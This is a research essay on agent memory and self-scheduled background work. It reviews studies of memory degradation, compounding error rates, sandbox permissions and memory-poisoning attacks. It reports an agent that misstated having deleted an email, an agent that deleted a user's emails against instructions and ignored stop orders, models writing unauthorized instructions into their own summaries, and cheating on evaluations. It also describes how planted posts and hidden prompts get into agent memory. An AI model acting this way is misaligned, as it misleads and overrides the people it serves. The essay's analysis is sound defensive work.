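For Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, adding abstractions to the trajectories cut success from 20.0% to 7.2%, below the 9.4% of the agent with no memory, while temporary guidance raised it to 30.6%. The test had only 60 tasks, so the drop from 20.0% to 7.2% amounts to nearly eight tasks per run, and the gap between 7.2% and 9.4% to about one. With both trajectories and abstractions, the agent averaged only 1.15 model calls per task, compared with 5.25 with trajectories alone, so many runs probably ended early. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with abstractions alone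 averaged 1.33 calls and still completed 18.9% of the tasks.

The paper's title overstates its results. Storing both trajectories and abstractions did worse than no memory only in that one setting, and every other form of memory beat the baseline in every setting. The table does show that stored abstractions rarely improved on the trajectories they came from. Storing both beat storing trajectories alone in only two of the nine settings, both with Gemma.

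On ScienceWorld, Gemma scored higher with both kinds of memory (56.3%) than with temporary guidance (54.1%). This gap too amounts to only about one task, and the temporary-guidance score had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across seeds, so I would call it a tie. Gemma was also the strongest of the three models without memory. A better model may write better rules or be quicker to ignore bad ones, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

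### Guidance for one task only

An agent with Anti-Persistence has four ways to use past experience. It can read old trajectories directly, extract action patterns from successes, write a plan from successes, or extract warnings from failures. A selector chooses among these options by their results on similar tasks. Each past attempt has a reward of *y* − λκ, where *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, κ is the number of extra model calls used to write guidance, and λ is a small penalty, 0.05 in the experiments. The selector averages the rewards for each option, giving more weight to similar and recent tasks. It then adds a bonus of *c*√(ln *N* / *n*), which makes it retry options it has seldom used. Here *N* is the number of past tasks in the comparison, *n* is the number that used the option, and *c* sets the size of the bonus.

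Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which the agent has to heat an egg. In two of ten similar past tasks, the agent used warnings from failures, with an average reward of 0.65. With *c* at 0.5, the bonus is 0.5 × √(ln 10 / 2), or 0.54, for a total of 1.19, the highest of the four. The model therefore reads three failed attempts and writes, among other warnings, that the agent must be holding an object before it can heat it. After the task, the trajectory goes into memory without the warnings.

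Another version of the agent stored the guidance for later retrieval instead of discarding it. Success rates were higher with discarded guidance in all four settings. For Llama-4-Scout, success on ALFWorld was 54.7% with discarded guidance and 26.7% with stored guidance, and on WebShop it was 46.3% and 34.0%. Qwen's differences were smaller, at 3.3 and 6.7 points. This comparison is better evidence against storing rules than the main table, where the temporary-guidance agent also benefits from its selector.

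An agent that discards its guidance loses good lessons along with bad ones and has to relearn the good ones. This added little work in these tests. Averaged over the nine settings, the agent made 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 with trajectories alone, although calls can differ greatly in length.

Reviewing skills before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new skill, Qwen's success on WebShop with abstraction memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved skills to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Pruning stored skills did not clearly help either. AutoRefine, which scores stored skills and regularly removes the weakest, beat plain abstraction memory in only one of six settings, though it also differs in how it writes and retrieves skills.

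### Does the agent write the same mistake again?

Anti-Persistence still allows errors to return. An agent that discarded its rule about rerunning tests would keep the trajectory with the failure, the rerun and the pass, and could infer the same rule from it next time. Its log of outcomes also affects which of the four options it chooses later.

Wang and colleagues break the risk in a single round of rule-writing into three probabilities. The first, *q*, is the chance that the agent's source material includes work done with a flawed rule in the prompt. Given such material, α is the chance that the new rule is also flawed, and η is the chance that the software then stores it. Their product, *q*αη, is the chance that a round stores a flawed rule based on work done with an earlier flawed rule. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, it would be 10% per round. A developer can lower *q* by leaving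 out suspect records, α by writing rules more carefully, and η by checking rules before storing them. Anti-Persistence prevents this outcome by never storing a rule, but a temporary rule can still be wrong and affect a trajectory.

There is little direct evidence that harmful rules in memory produce more harmful rules. The researchers flagged a stored rule if test tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that did not. They then traced which later rules came from trajectories that had a flagged rule in the prompt. In most of the six settings, these later rules were flagged more often than other rules, by as much as 55 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld. However, a rule can look harmful because the agent retrieves it for hard tasks, and rules derived from it may concern the same tasks. The paper also does not give the number of rules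 in each group.

A smaller experiment measured the immediate effect of a wrong rule. GPT-5.5 wrote matching pairs of correct and incorrect skills for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Qwen completed 23.0% of the tasks without skills, 40.0% with the correct ones and 20.0% with the incorrect ones. Compared with having no skills, it completed about five more tasks with the correct ones and about one fewer with the incorrect ones. The experiment did not test whether the resulting trajectories produced new wrong rules. Such reproduction is plausible and would explain some of the main results, but propagation alone might explain them too.

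### Correct experience, faulty rules

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory can become faulty even when a model learns only from correct solutions. The test used 19 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI that GPT-5.4 had already solved without memory. After each puzzle, the model was shown the correct solution and updated a store of lessons. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved all 19.

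Accuracy also fell when the researchers ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. It averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after the first round and 38.5% after the tenth.

This result changes the advice that follows from Xiong and colleagues' work, because their strictest check would have admitted every solution in this experiment and the memory still deteriorated. Filtering protects an agent that reuses whole past jobs, but it doesn't prevent the errors an agent can introduce when it keeps rewriting its experience as rules.

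Zhang and colleagues tested which part of an update does the damage by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see and change. With ordinary updates, its accuracy was 43.2%. Accuracy rose to 50.0% when the model could add lessons but not edit or delete old ones, and to 70.0% when the researchers also hid the old lessons while it wrote new ones. With the raw trajectories and no lessons, it reached 76.6%. Zhang and colleagues consider editing entries in place the most damaging step, but hiding the old lessons raised accuracy by a further 20 points. This result is the best support so far for the idea behind reproduction, since flaws in old lessons can carry over into new ones even when all the underlying experience is correct.

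The model produced faulty lessons when it combined puzzles that needed different methods, or when it dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, much as a summary might lose the words "in production code" from the `unwrap()` correction. When it saw a narrow run of similar puzzles, it learned their surface details and then failed on simple variations. In WebShop, one stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought something. Removing that workflow raised the success rate.

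More capable models had the same problem. Four models had full control over their own memory, including the power to revise and delete entries. GPT-5.5 started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, keeping part of its gain. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 28% and ended at 18%.

Like Wang and colleagues, they recommend keeping the raw trajectories and turning them into rules only selectively. Agents that could choose between the two mostly kept raw records, and they generally did better than agents that had to write lessons at every step. In one exception, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of AppWorld tasks with ACE, a method that maintains a written playbook, and at most 70% with stored trajectories. Zhang and colleagues also accept that raw histories cannot grow forever, so agents will eventually need reliable ways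 to condense them.

### Errors that survive contrary evidence

Some agents rewrite their notes at every step of a task, using the previous notes and the latest observation. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to false claims in such notes. They use the term "self-consistency bias" for cases where a claim that was already wrong in the previous notes persists in the new ones. Successive versions may agree that a step is finished because each one copied the last, so their agreement is not evidence that the agent finished it.

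In one run, the notes placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The update corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot. That claim stayed in the notes for several more updates, although later observations still showed the pot was empty. It eventually became vague and disappeared, but the notes never recorded that the pot was empty. The location error also came back while the agent was still in the kitchen.

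Choi and colleagues picked this run after the fact and used a small model, so the case shows that such errors occur but not how often. They also trained agents in several ways meant to improve the notes. The average score on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks rose from 45.2 to 49.0 when the model had to predict a reward signal tied to task progress, and to 48.6 when it was instead penalized if altered notes changed its internal state too much. They did not measure whether either method reduced false claims, and the higher scores don't show that it did. Fewer false claims alone would not show that the notes had improved, because an agent can also remove errors by forgetting everything.

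### Two routes back into a conversation

In a chat, an assistant's mistake can return through stored memory or through the user. Suppose the assistant says that a dental appointment is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday. The software may store the wrong day, or the user may believe the assistant and ask how to prepare for Thursday. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first route the memory-update path and the second the question-feedback path.

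To separate the effect of an error in memory from its effect through the user's questions, the researchers wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns and planted one error in the third turn. They ran each conversation in four versions: with no error, with the error passed only to the memory, with the error passed only to the simulated user who wrote the next question, and with the error passed to both. The effect of each path is the difference between its version and the one with no error. Two small models, Qwen2.5 and OLMo3, each with 7 billion parameters, played the assistant.

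With both paths open, Qwen's next answer contained the error 58 percentage points more often than in the clean version, and OLMo's 64 points more often. By the last turn, twelve turns after the error, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points. But the error lasted longer in the memory, and a direct question about the fact could still bring it out after it had disappeared from ordinary answers, when a user would have little reason to look for it.

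The memory path contributed more than the question path to this lingering effect. Opening both paths usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, probably because a second path does little once the first has produced the error. The analysis covered only the 125 Qwen and 120 OLMo conversations in which the error had entered memory, so these figures don't show how often errors do so.

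They also found that the error gradually faded from a memory that the model rewrote after every turn, but stayed in one that kept each exchange as a separate entry. This complicates the case for raw records, because rewriting can remove errors as well as the good lessons it destroyed in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. An archive keeps both until someone deletes them.

Finally, Xiao and colleagues tried repairing the rewritten memory with Qwen, shortly after the error entered. Without repair, direct questions brought out the error 17.8 percentage points more often than in the clean version, on average over the remaining turns. Restoring only the conversation reduced this excess by 27.5%, restoring only the memory by 70.2%, and restoring both by 98.3%. A user who corrects the assistant in the chat may leave most of the problem in place if the correction never reaches the memory. Cleaning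 only the memory also leaves part of the problem if the wrong premise remains in the conversation, as it would in a resumed Codex thread. Restoring both required clean copies from the parallel version without the error, which an ordinary user does not have.

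## How reliable is work that an agent schedules for itself?

A person who starts every job and reads every answer catches some mistakes without looking for them. Scheduled work removes that check. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to look at a code change every 30 minutes and fix whatever the reviewers object to. If the agent misreads a comment at 11 p.m., it builds on the misreading at 11:30 and again at midnight, and the programmer doesn't find out until morning. A saved prompt also keeps running after its purpose has passed, so an instruction to get the code ready for Friday's release will run again on Monday unless someone cancels it. And at each wake-up, the model has to decide without help whether to act, report, keep quiet or stop.

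The evidence on how reliably agents carry out work they schedule for themselves comes from a few benchmarks, one two-week trial and one well-documented accident.

### Small error rates, many wake-ups

If each wake-up goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 100 wake-ups in a row all go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. By default, OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes, which is 48 times a day and 336 times a week (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). At the same 99% rate, the agent would get through a day without an error about 62% of the time, and a week about 3% of the time.

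A check can examine the result of every wake-up and repair the errors it finds. If *p* is the chance of an error at each wake-up and *c* is the share of errors that the check repairs, the chance that *n* wake-ups leave no error behind is (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. The table uses a *p* of 1%.

| Errors caught and repaired | 100 wake-ups | One week of half-hourly wake-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 3% |
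| Half | 61% | 19% |
| 90% | 90% | 71% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% |

A check that catches nine errors in ten helps as much as a model that makes a tenth as many. For a coding agent, the project's tests can serve as the check. But the formula assumes that the agent can repair the error, as it can with a bad edit. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, have to be checked beforehand. The check also needs to rest on something other than the agent's own judgment. In the experiments on stored jobs described earlier, approval by a language model protected the memory much less than comparison with correct answers did. If the check also rejects 2% of good results, it raises about two false alarms per 100 wake-ups, compared with an average of one real error, and the user may stop reading the alarms.

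The weakest assumption is that runs fail independently, because all the runs of a job share a model, a saved prompt and often a memory. Suppose 100 jobs each run 100 times, and one has a faulty prompt that spoils every run while the other 99 run cleanly. The average error rate is still 1%, but all 100 failures fall on one job. Retrying won't fix that job, but reading its first results will probably reveal the fault. OpenAI advises users to try a prompt by hand in an ordinary thread before scheduling it, and to review the first few outputs. This helps with faults that are there from the start, but does little against those that appear only after a thread has grown or the data has changed.

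### How reliability shortens the usable job

A single long run has the same problem as many short ones. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* cites METR's horizons at both 50% and 80% reliability. The 80% horizon is shorter, and we can estimate roughly how much shorter with a simple mathematical model.

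If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a job, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes ten-hour jobs half the time would then manage 80% reliability only on jobs of up to 3.2 hours. For 99% reliability, the limit would be about nine minutes. Someone who leaves a job running every night cares more about that limit than about the 50% horizon. METR estimates its horizons from test results, not this formula, so its gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be wider or narrower.

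Checks along the way also change this result. If the same ten-hour job is split into 40 15-minute pieces, and a check after each piece catches and repairs 90% of the errors, the chance of success rises from 50% to about 93%.

The horizons have become harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication.) Cheating is a particular concern in unattended work, because a completion test that can be cheated gives the same result whether or not the agent did the task as intended.

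### What a job needs in order to resume

OpenAI's main example of a long job is an experiment in which one of its employees gave Codex an empty repository, full access and the task of building a design tool. Codex worked for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code.

Four text files guided the run. The first contained a fixed specification: goals, non-goals, hard constraints and a "done when" section with checks and a demonstration to perform. The second divided the work into milestones, each small enough to finish in one pass, with its own acceptance criteria and test commands. A stop-and-fix rule required Codex to fix any failure before moving on, and notes on past decisions were meant to keep it from switching back and forth between designs. The third file contained instructions for Codex to follow the plan and keep its changes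 within scope. The fourth was a running log of what was finished, what came next and which problems remained.

The OpenAI author credits these files with preventing drift, and considers the result real and testable but not ready for production. The evidence is one run, chosen by the vendor, with no comparison run without the files. It shows that a job of this length can succeed, but not how often such jobs succeed or how much the files contributed.

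Codex ran continuously for those 25 hours, so the files didn't need to specify when its next run should start. They also contain little about dealing with other people, since the whole job took place inside one repository. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, a white paper about how the Codex user Jason Liu organizes his work, covers both points. One of its prompts tells Codex to look for unanswered Slack and Gmail messages every 30 minutes and draft replies, but to send nothing without approval. Together, the two documents describe five parts of a resumable job. The table fills them in for a job like the Slack and Gmail one.

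| Part | What the agent would find written down | Likely failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find messages that need an answer and draft replies | It works on something nobody asked for |
| State | Messages already handled, drafts awaiting review | It drafts the same reply twice |
| Completion test | Each message has a draft or a stated reason for skipping it | It stops early, or not at all |
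| Next check | In 30 minutes, until Friday at 6 p.m. | It checks too often, or for months |
| Limits of authority | Draft only; ask before offering a refund | It sends something the user can't take back |

The instructions for Codex's Persistent mode ask the model to record much the same things before each sleep.

An agent's record of its work is the part most likely to go wrong without anyone noticing. If a run posts a comment and crashes before logging it, the next run will read the log and post the comment again. An agent can avoid this by checking the outside service before it acts, or by logging what it is about to do and confirming it afterward. Conversely, if the log wrongly marks a task as done, every later run may skip it. Logging the test command and its output is safer than logging only that the tests pass, because the next run can repeat the command.

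OpenAI's white paper contrasts a weak completion test, "Implement the plan in this Markdown file," with a strong one, which requires Codex to port a software library to another language, keep its public interface compatible, pass the original library's tests and document the differences. Monitoring jobs have no such test. A thread automation can run until a condition is met, but that may never happen, as when Codex waits for a support agent who never joins the chat. The table therefore includes an end date.

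### Permissions when nobody can answer

When a person is present, Codex can ask for approval before it does something risky. Automations use the approval policy "never" where the organization allows it, so the sandbox alone determines what a run can do.

In read-only mode, a tool call fails if it would change files, reach the network or operate other apps on the computer. Workspace-write mode lets Codex change files inside the project, but still blocks changes to files elsewhere and access to the network and other apps. With full access, Codex can do all of this without asking, and OpenAI warns that background automations then "carry elevated risk". OpenAI recommends workspace-write, combined with rules that let particular commands run outside the sandbox.

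Automations use the user's default sandbox setting, which can surprise people. A programmer who chose full access for daytime work, while watching each command, has given the same access to a run at 3 a.m. An organization's administrators can forbid full access or the "never" approval policy. Without "never", an automation falls back on the approval behavior of the mode the user selected, so an overnight run may stop at its first request for approval. This is annoying when the blocked command is harmless, but most users would want the run to stop before deleting data.

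Codex can also limit the damage by working in a worktree, a separate working copy of a project under version control. Without one, it may change files the user is editing. Automations in projects without version control can't use a worktree, so they work directly in the project folder.

All these limits apply whatever the model writes or overlooks. But "Do not send anything without approval" is only an instruction in the prompt, so if the connected email account allows sending, the user is relying on the model to comply at every one of those 336 weekly wake-ups. In the white paper's examples, the user keeps the final say over approvals, publication and irreversible steps. Where a service offers a permission to draft but not to send, choosing it prevents the agent from sending email even if the model ignores the prompt.

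### Judging when to help

An automation already has a task, but an always-on assistant must also judge whether the user needs help at all. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this judgment with records of real computer use. Volunteers, mostly students, let software capture their screens once a second, for more than 500 hours in total. Given the last five minutes of activity, a model must predict whether the user needs help now. Moments when the user turned to an AI chatbot count as a yes. As negative examples, the researchers picked similar-looking moments when the user did not.

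Among models that received only instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most accurate at judging when to offer help, at 64.4%. Of its offers, 60.8% came when the user wanted help, and it recognized 81.1% of such moments. These figures imply that roughly half the test moments called for help, so a coin toss would score about 50%. They also imply that the model offered help in about 52% of the moments when the user didn't want it.

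That false-alarm rate matters most outside the test, where people need help less than half the time. If only one moment in ten called for help and the model's rates stayed the same, about 15% of its interruptions would be welcome. The real share is probably higher, since Tang and colleagues left out easy cases such as periods of inactivity, and a user may be glad of help they didn't ask for. Even so, an assistant that checks every few minutes would need a much lower false-alarm rate for most people to keep it switched on.

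Guessing what kind of help the user wanted was harder still, and the best prompted model chose the right category about 38% of the time. Training on 741 examples of real behavior raised the timing accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it to 62.1%. Adding long-term memory that organized a user's past habits into a graph of linked facts raised overall accuracy from 53.7% to 60.1%. The tests included none of the strongest models of 2026, so current products may do better.

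In the earlier *Proactive Agent* (2024), models also spoke up too often, even when told to offer only essential help. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mostly helped when the user needed it but failed to stay silent when the user didn't. A more capable model won't necessarily fix this, because completing tasks and anticipating needs are partly separate abilities. *π-Bench* (2026) scores them separately on 100 tasks with five invented users, who leave some of their wishes unstated, and finds a clear difference between the two abilities. Earlier interactions with the same user helped agents infer unstated wishes in later tasks.

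*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) uses a more cautious design that separates continuous monitoring from carrying out a task. If the user must agree before the assistant starts the task, a wrong guess leads only to an interruption rather than an unwanted action. The researchers also built simulated users who navigate apps and react to the assistant, reasoning that its behavior changes theirs. A fixed recording like ProAgentBench's can't capture these reactions, including whether a user would have accepted the assistant's offer.

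OpenAI offered unrequested help through Pulse, a ChatGPT briefing. Users could rate the results and, before 10 p.m., request topics for the next morning. OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026 and introduced a page for scheduled tasks, including ones that monitor the web or connected apps, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026). Pro subscribers kept Pulse for another 14 days.

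OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* explains Pulse's retirement by saying that proactive features turned out to be most useful when they were personal, led to action and let the user steer. It also says that people used tasks heavily once these appeared inside Pulse. The page gives no figures for this explanation and doesn't mention the complaint, described earlier, that Pulse kept returning to settled matters. The retirement is therefore weak evidence about the model's judgment. A ChatGPT user who wants a daily briefing now has to ask for one.

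### Background jobs that did not end

In the *Agents of Chaos* trial, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine with email, persistent files, the chat service Discord and unrestricted command-line access. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break them. The aim was to find failures that can happen, so the cases don't measure how often they do.

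The researchers tried four times to trap agents in endless activity. In the first attempt, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to check for recently changed files until nothing more had changed, but Ash finished after about three minutes.

Next, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and to watch the file for signs that it was out of date. Ash started one background script to update the file and another to monitor it, gave neither a stopping condition, and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly said that they would waste resources and leave processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

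In the third attempt, an agent called Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a twin, but recovered after about six minutes. In the fourth, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question, and they did so for at least nine days. During that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a recurring job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

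The conversation used about 60,000 tokens in nine days, less than half a percent of what OpenAI's design-tool run used in 25 hours. Shapira and colleagues call this use of resources disproportionate, but it was small in absolute terms. The missing end date is more serious, because an expensive task set up the same way would run just as long. The researchers were trying to cause loops, but an ordinary user could easily make the same request to keep a timestamp up to date.

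The agents' reports of what they had done weren't reliable. One agent, Ash, claimed to have deleted a confidential email when it had only reset its own mail program, and its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. Agents also didn't always stop when they said they would. After a dispute about privacy, Ash declared more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who addressed it, because it couldn't mute the channel. To end a job reliably, the surrounding software has to cancel the schedule and kill any processes the agent has started.

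Heartbeats and timed jobs also had the opposite problem of frequently failing to run, which an upgrade on February 10 only partly fixed. Even after the upgrade, the agents didn't use these tools to pursue a goal in steps unless a person explicitly told them how. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions instead.

Jobs that fail to run are easy to miss because jobs that do run often report nothing either. When an OpenClaw heartbeat finds nothing that needs attention, the software suppresses the reply. Codex archives runs that have nothing to report, and its project automations need the app to be running, so a closed laptop and a clean result both add nothing to the inbox. The user can't tell whether all was well, the agent missed something or the job never started. A daily count of completed runs would at least show whether the jobs ran.

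### The deleted emails

Later that month, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She started the run herself and followed it on her phone, so it wasn't self-scheduled work. But her instruction to wait and her orders to stop both failed, and users of scheduled work have to rely on the same kinds of instructions.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts. Yue had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same routine had worked on a test inbox for weeks. On her real inbox, the agent began trashing messages in bulk. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing and ordering it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't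 stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Fortune (2026) quotes a speaker at a trade fair who said Yue had lost her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. One command in the screenshot was meant to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep.

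Yue blamed compaction. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered a compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". This fits how compaction works, since her instruction came at the start of a session that then filled with email. But the screenshot doesn't show the summary, so outsiders can't confirm that it left out the instruction.

A lost instruction would explain why the agent didn't wait for approval, but not why it carried on after three new orders to stop. The software may have held Yue's messages back until the current run was over, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. The screenshot doesn't show which happened. In either case, she needed a stop button that didn't depend on the model reading her messages.

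A summary can also contain instructions that no user gave. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models in training had written unauthorized instructions into their own compaction summaries. Willison (2026) discusses this finding in *Self-generated prompt injections in compaction summaries*.

OpenClaw has two features that might have preserved Yue's instruction. According to Shapira and colleagues, it prompts the model to save important information before a compaction, and it inserts the agent's files of standing instructions into the prompt at every turn. If the instruction to confirm before deleting had been in one of those files, it would have been in the prompt again after the compaction. Because it was in the chat, it lasted only as long as the summary or the model's own notes preserved it. But the agent can edit the files, and it may disregard a rule even when the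 rule is in its prompt. If the agent had only had permission to read and label mail, it would still have been unable to delete any after the compaction.

Her weeks of success on the test inbox were evidence only about small inboxes. The failure she described begins when the context window fills up, and the test inbox never filled it. To find the failure beforehand, she would have needed to test the agent on a copy of the full inbox for long enough to force at least one compaction.

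## What enters memory while nobody is watching?

A scheduled run can cause trouble even if it only reads, because what it reads may end up in the agent's memory. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks its user's email in the background. One message seems to come from a colleague and recommends a particular version of a program for an upcoming deployment. It contains no hidden commands, only this useful-looking recommendation, and the user never opens it. Several days later, the user asks the agent to deploy the program, and the agent picks that version because it has stored the recommendation.

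### How a stranger's claim becomes the agent's own

Zhang and colleagues split this path into exposure, memory and behavior. Exposure happens because an OpenClaw heartbeat runs by default in the same session as the user's conversation. Whatever the agent reads in an inbox, feed or forum enters the context for its next answer, but the chat window doesn't show it.

The claim can then influence the agent for as long as it stays in the session, and for longer if the agent saves it to long-term memory. The user may trigger that save with a routine request to note down anything useful from the day, without knowing that the session contains a forum post from 3 a.m. OpenClaw can also save before a compaction without being asked.

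In a later session, the agent reads the saved note alongside entries that came from the user, often with nothing to tell them apart. When an agent looks up a page to answer a question, it will probably cite it, so the user can judge the source. But when the agent recalls the same claim from memory, it presents the claim as its own knowledge, which Zhang and colleagues call "source laundering".

### The heartbeat study

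To measure each step, the researchers built MissClaw, an isolated replica of Moltbook. Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network whose members are mostly AI agents. The replica let the researchers control what each agent saw without exposing real users' agents to false claims. They ran five OpenClaw agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, each with a different persona, such as Bold or Skeptical.

The false posts covered three domains, with three cases in each. In software security, each post recommended a version of a real package that had a publicly known flaw. In finance, each post praised one of two fictional cryptocurrency services and left out a structural weakness. In academic work, each post cited a paper that doesn't exist. A language model judged whether the agent later recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or used the invented paper.

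In the first test, an agent read a post during a heartbeat and immediately received a related task in the same session. The researchers varied whether a moderator or an ordinary member wrote the post, and whether the comments all agreed or included at least one doubt. Posts misled agents most often when a moderator had written them and every comment agreed. Agreement mattered more than the author's rank, which helps attackers because opening several accounts is easier than becoming a moderator.

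The 61% in the paper's summary matches the result for the Bold persona under these strongest conditions. The Skeptical agent was misled 17% of the time, and the average for all five was about 47%. Access to web search left Bold at 61% and lowered Skeptical to 11%. Agents could choose whether to search, and some didn't, while others searched and still trusted the post.

The second test kept the moderator and the unanimous comments but added ordinary tasks and a request to save. The researchers then opened a new session and gave the agent a related task. A third test hid the false post among 19 harmless ones in a growing feed. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent saved the false claim and the percentage in which it later acted on it.

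| User's request to save | One post: saved | Acted on later | Acted on, with web search | One post in 20: saved | Acted on later | Acted on, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Casual hint | 26.7 | 17.8 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Polite request | 40.0 | 24.4 | 11.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Save everything important | 64.4 | 42.2 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
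| Review the session and save useful findings to the memory file | 91.1 | 75.6 | 42.2 | 28.9 | 17.8 | 11.1 |

The other two headline figures, 91% for saving and 76% for later influence, come from the bottom row. Both depended on a heartbeat aimed at a single post, comments that all supported the post, and an explicit request to review the session. The 76% also depended on the agent having no web search. In the mixed feed, the same request led to 29% for saving and 18% for later influence.

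These percentages fit 45 runs per row, one for each agent and case, so 18% would be eight runs. Eight runs are enough to show that a false post can travel the whole path in a mixed feed, but too few to estimate how often this would happen to an ordinary user. The zeros in the top row should reassure only users who never ask their agent to save anything and whose software doesn't save automatically.

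Agents with web search still recommended the flawed software versions in 60% of runs after the strongest save request, even though the flaws were publicly documented.

### What has changed since January 2026

All these results are for the OpenClaw version of January 24, 2026. A fix proposed on February 16 would remove the closing turns of heartbeats that found nothing to report from the session's transcript, and a later update introduced this change. Zhang and colleagues consider it a partial fix, because the agent can still process outside content in the context it shares with the user.

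A larger change came on March 14, when OpenClaw added an option to start every heartbeat in a fresh session. The developer George Zhang (2026) writes in *Generated Docs Artifacts*, a page from a copy of the code repository, that one benefit is lower cost, because a heartbeat would use about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens instead of about 100,000. In July 2026, OpenClaw's documentation still listed the fresh session under optional tuning, so users who had never changed the setting kept the shared session.

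### Memories planted on purpose

The forum posts in the heartbeat study were ordinary misinformation, but some companies already target assistants' memory directly. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products. The companies were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and they hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarize a page.

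Microsoft counted attempts but not how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported cases in its own Copilot. These buttons also work only if the user clicks them. But Microsoft lists instructions hidden in emails, documents and web pages as another route, and an agent can come across those during a background run.

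Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested OpenClaw and Hermes with planted content of several kinds. On average, OpenClaw stored it in 34% of tests and Hermes in 67%. The stored content changed the agent's behavior in a related later session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

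Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to design. Hermes saves more readily and puts its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw, by their account, has to search for an entry first. The gap was widest for false statements that read like ordinary facts, which OpenClaw stored in 8% of tests and Hermes in 65%. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. In domains such as email and web browsing, the researchers supplied the content directly instead of letting the agent fetch it.

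Filters designed to catch malicious instructions don't solve this problem. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried detected 84% of planted content that showed explicit signs of manipulation, but only 43% of content that resembled legitimate information. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that defenses that check entries before storing them also become much less effective when attacks are less direct.

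A planted entry has less effect when memory already holds other material. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed one planted text through five memory systems while agents continued with other tasks. In the basic test, four systems stored at least part of the text in about 98% of runs, and it affected between 8% and 21% of later tasks, depending on the system. In a broader test with mixed kinds of work, the memory was first filled with about 48 ordinary conversations. This weakened the effect in every system, to at most 5.3% of later tasks.

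A low rate per task can still affect many users over time. With Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, the planted text influenced at least one later task in 45% of runs. The agents also copied the planted text into new entries. In the basic test, between 18% and 40% of the later tasks that retrieved the text received at least one of these copies, so deleting only the original would not have removed the text.

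### Fresh sessions for background runs

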